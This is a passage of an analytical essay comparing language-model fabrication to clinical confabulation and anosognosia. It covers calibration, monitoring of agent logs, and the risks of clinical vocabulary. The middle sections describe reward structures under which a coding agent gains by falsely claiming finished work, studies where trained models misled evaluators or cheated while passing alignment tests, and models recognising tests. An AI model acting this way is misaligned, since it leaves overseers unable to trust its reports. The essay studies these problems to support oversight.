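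Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation altogether. They argue that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learns which words go together and has no internal way to detect that it lacks a fact. In their view, better rewards can change how a model phrases its answers but cannot give it this ability. They instead propose a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail. They report that it prevented every false answer in their experiments.

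That result shows that an external check can work, but it doesn't rule out an internal one. Ackermann and Emanuilov also stress that a transformer must always produce text, but "I don't know" is text, and a model can learn to produce it. They accept this but doubt that a model could learn when to say it. The features that made Claude decline to answer about Michael Batkin are evidence against their view, because their argument rules out even a rough signal of ignorance.

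*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. By that standard, "I don't know" is a failure whenever a right answer exists, so the proof does not rule out a model that declines to answer whenever it would otherwise be wrong.

There is also evidence that models start out well calibrated and partly lose this in post-training. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If 70% of a well-calibrated model's answers to a question have the same meaning, that answer should be right about 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested before post-training, including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but that post-training could harm their calibration. *Calibration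 as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports that training on instructions and human feedback can harm calibration while accuracy improves. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a different reward to improve calibration again.

This makes models look somewhat more like patients, who also had an ability before they lost it. But a calibrated model does not necessarily monitor its answers. A model that spread its answers evenly across all 365 possible birthdays could be perfectly calibrated and still name the wrong date almost every time. Monitoring requires something that uses the spread of answers to decide whether the model should answer, as the check with two answers does. Good calibration on trivia also does not show that a model can detect a missing file.

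### Why sincerity is harder to assume

Doctors have good reason to think most confabulating patients are sincere. Nobody has spent months rewarding them for convincing answers, whereas developers may have done something close to that with a model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones. A reward model, which learns to predict those ratings, can pick up the same preference and score a plausible fabrication above an admission of ignorance.

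Training can reward false claims about finished work in the same way. Suppose a coding agent earns one point when a grader accepts that it has completed a task, and nothing when it admits failure. If the grader catches one false claim in ten, a false claim earns 0.9 points on average. If each false claim that the grader catches also costs K points, the average is

0.9 − 0.1K.

Admitting failure is then the better option only if K is more than 9. With a smaller penalty, training would favour false claims whether or not the agent had anything like an intention to deceive.

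Some evidence suggests that training can have this effect. Naboulsi describes a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people evaluating them, although nobody had intended to teach them this. A probe trained to detect deliberately misleading answers did not generalize to these unintended ones. Naboulsi also describes a 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a model on 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. The model then misbehaved well beyond those environments, but it looked as good as before on many standard alignment tests.

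Recent models also show signs of recognising tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Some methods, such as checking a claim against a log, work whether or not a model is sincere, but interviews depend more on sincerity. When a patient admits to paralysis after it has been demonstrated to her, this usually suggests that she has learned something. A model may make a similar admission because its training rewarded admissions to that kind of question, and it may still deny the same problem during ordinary work.

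Doctors cannot be certain that a patient is sincere, as Babinski recognised, but it is usually reasonable to start by assuming so. A model's developers may have rewarded insincere answers themselves, so they need to test for insincerity.

### What researchers can do with models but not with patients

Some of the differences make models easier to study. A neurologist cannot consult a record of what a patient's visual cortex sent to the speech areas during an interview, but an overseer can usually read the log of an agent's tool calls. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that overseers now commonly use a language model to review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning, or both. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes ordinary mistakes among the problems such monitoring should detect, so overseers can use monitoring even when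 they don't suspect deception.

A log can prove that a tool returned a result, but not that the model used it. Even so, a tester who has a log should read it before asking the model what happened.

Researchers can also test a model repeatedly from exactly the same starting point, whereas a patient may grow tired or recover between sessions. They can start 200 fresh copies of a conversation and change one word in half of them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* notes that invented facts often differ from run to run. This helps explain why Kalai and colleagues could reduce errors by comparing just two answers.

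Researchers cannot ethically give people strokes, so they have to compare patients whose injuries differ in size, location and age, and they rarely have test results from before the injury. With a model, they can remove one file, disable one tool or, as Izawa and colleagues did, compress the weights, and then compare the same model with and without the deficit. Naboulsi could also compare models before and after each stage of post-training.

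Deficits that testers create may be more clear-cut than real ones. A model that reports that a contract is missing may still accept one that lost its last three pages during conversion, so tests also need to include partial failures.

Researchers with a model's weights can also read its internal activations, change them and see whether the model's report changes. Pacella and colleagues had to estimate which nerve pathways a stroke had cut, and they could not reconnect one to see whether awareness returned. But researchers who can read every number in a network still have to work out what the numbers mean, and people who use a company's model through its app usually cannot see them.

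### The objection to clinical language

Clinical words may encourage false beliefs about AI, even if the methods are useful. Saying that a patient has anosognosia implies that she could have been aware of her paralysis. Using the word for a model may suggest that the model has a mind that is no longer aware of its own condition.

*Large Language Models as Inadvertent Models of Dementia with Lewy Bodies* (2026) compares fabrication by language models to a form of dementia, but says the resemblance is strictly structural. A critique of the article argues that such comparisons still imply that software has a grasp of reality that can break down. It also argues that they make fabrication look like an illness, when it partly reflects companies' decisions about what to build and release.

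The critique carries little authority as a source because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote it from a set of instructions, but its point about responsibility is good. "The company released the product without a check for failed uploads" identifies who could fix the problem, while "the model has anosognosia" does not. The critique's objection even to saying that models produce explanations and arguments is less convincing. Engineers need some way to describe what a model writes, and readers can understand those words without concluding that it has a mind.

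The best answer to the objection is to use the tests without the diagnosis. In a missing-input test, the tester can count the replies that describe a missing chart without taking a position on whether the model is aware of anything. An engineer learns more from "it described a missing chart in 9 of 100 replies" than from "it has mild anosognosia", and the count does not suggest that the model has a disease.

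Even when results are reported plainly, a medical name can mislead because it creates expectations about the cause. A doctor who diagnoses Anton syndrome can expect to find damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain. An engineer who applies the same label to a model can't infer from it where the fault lies, and still has to check whether the model received the image.
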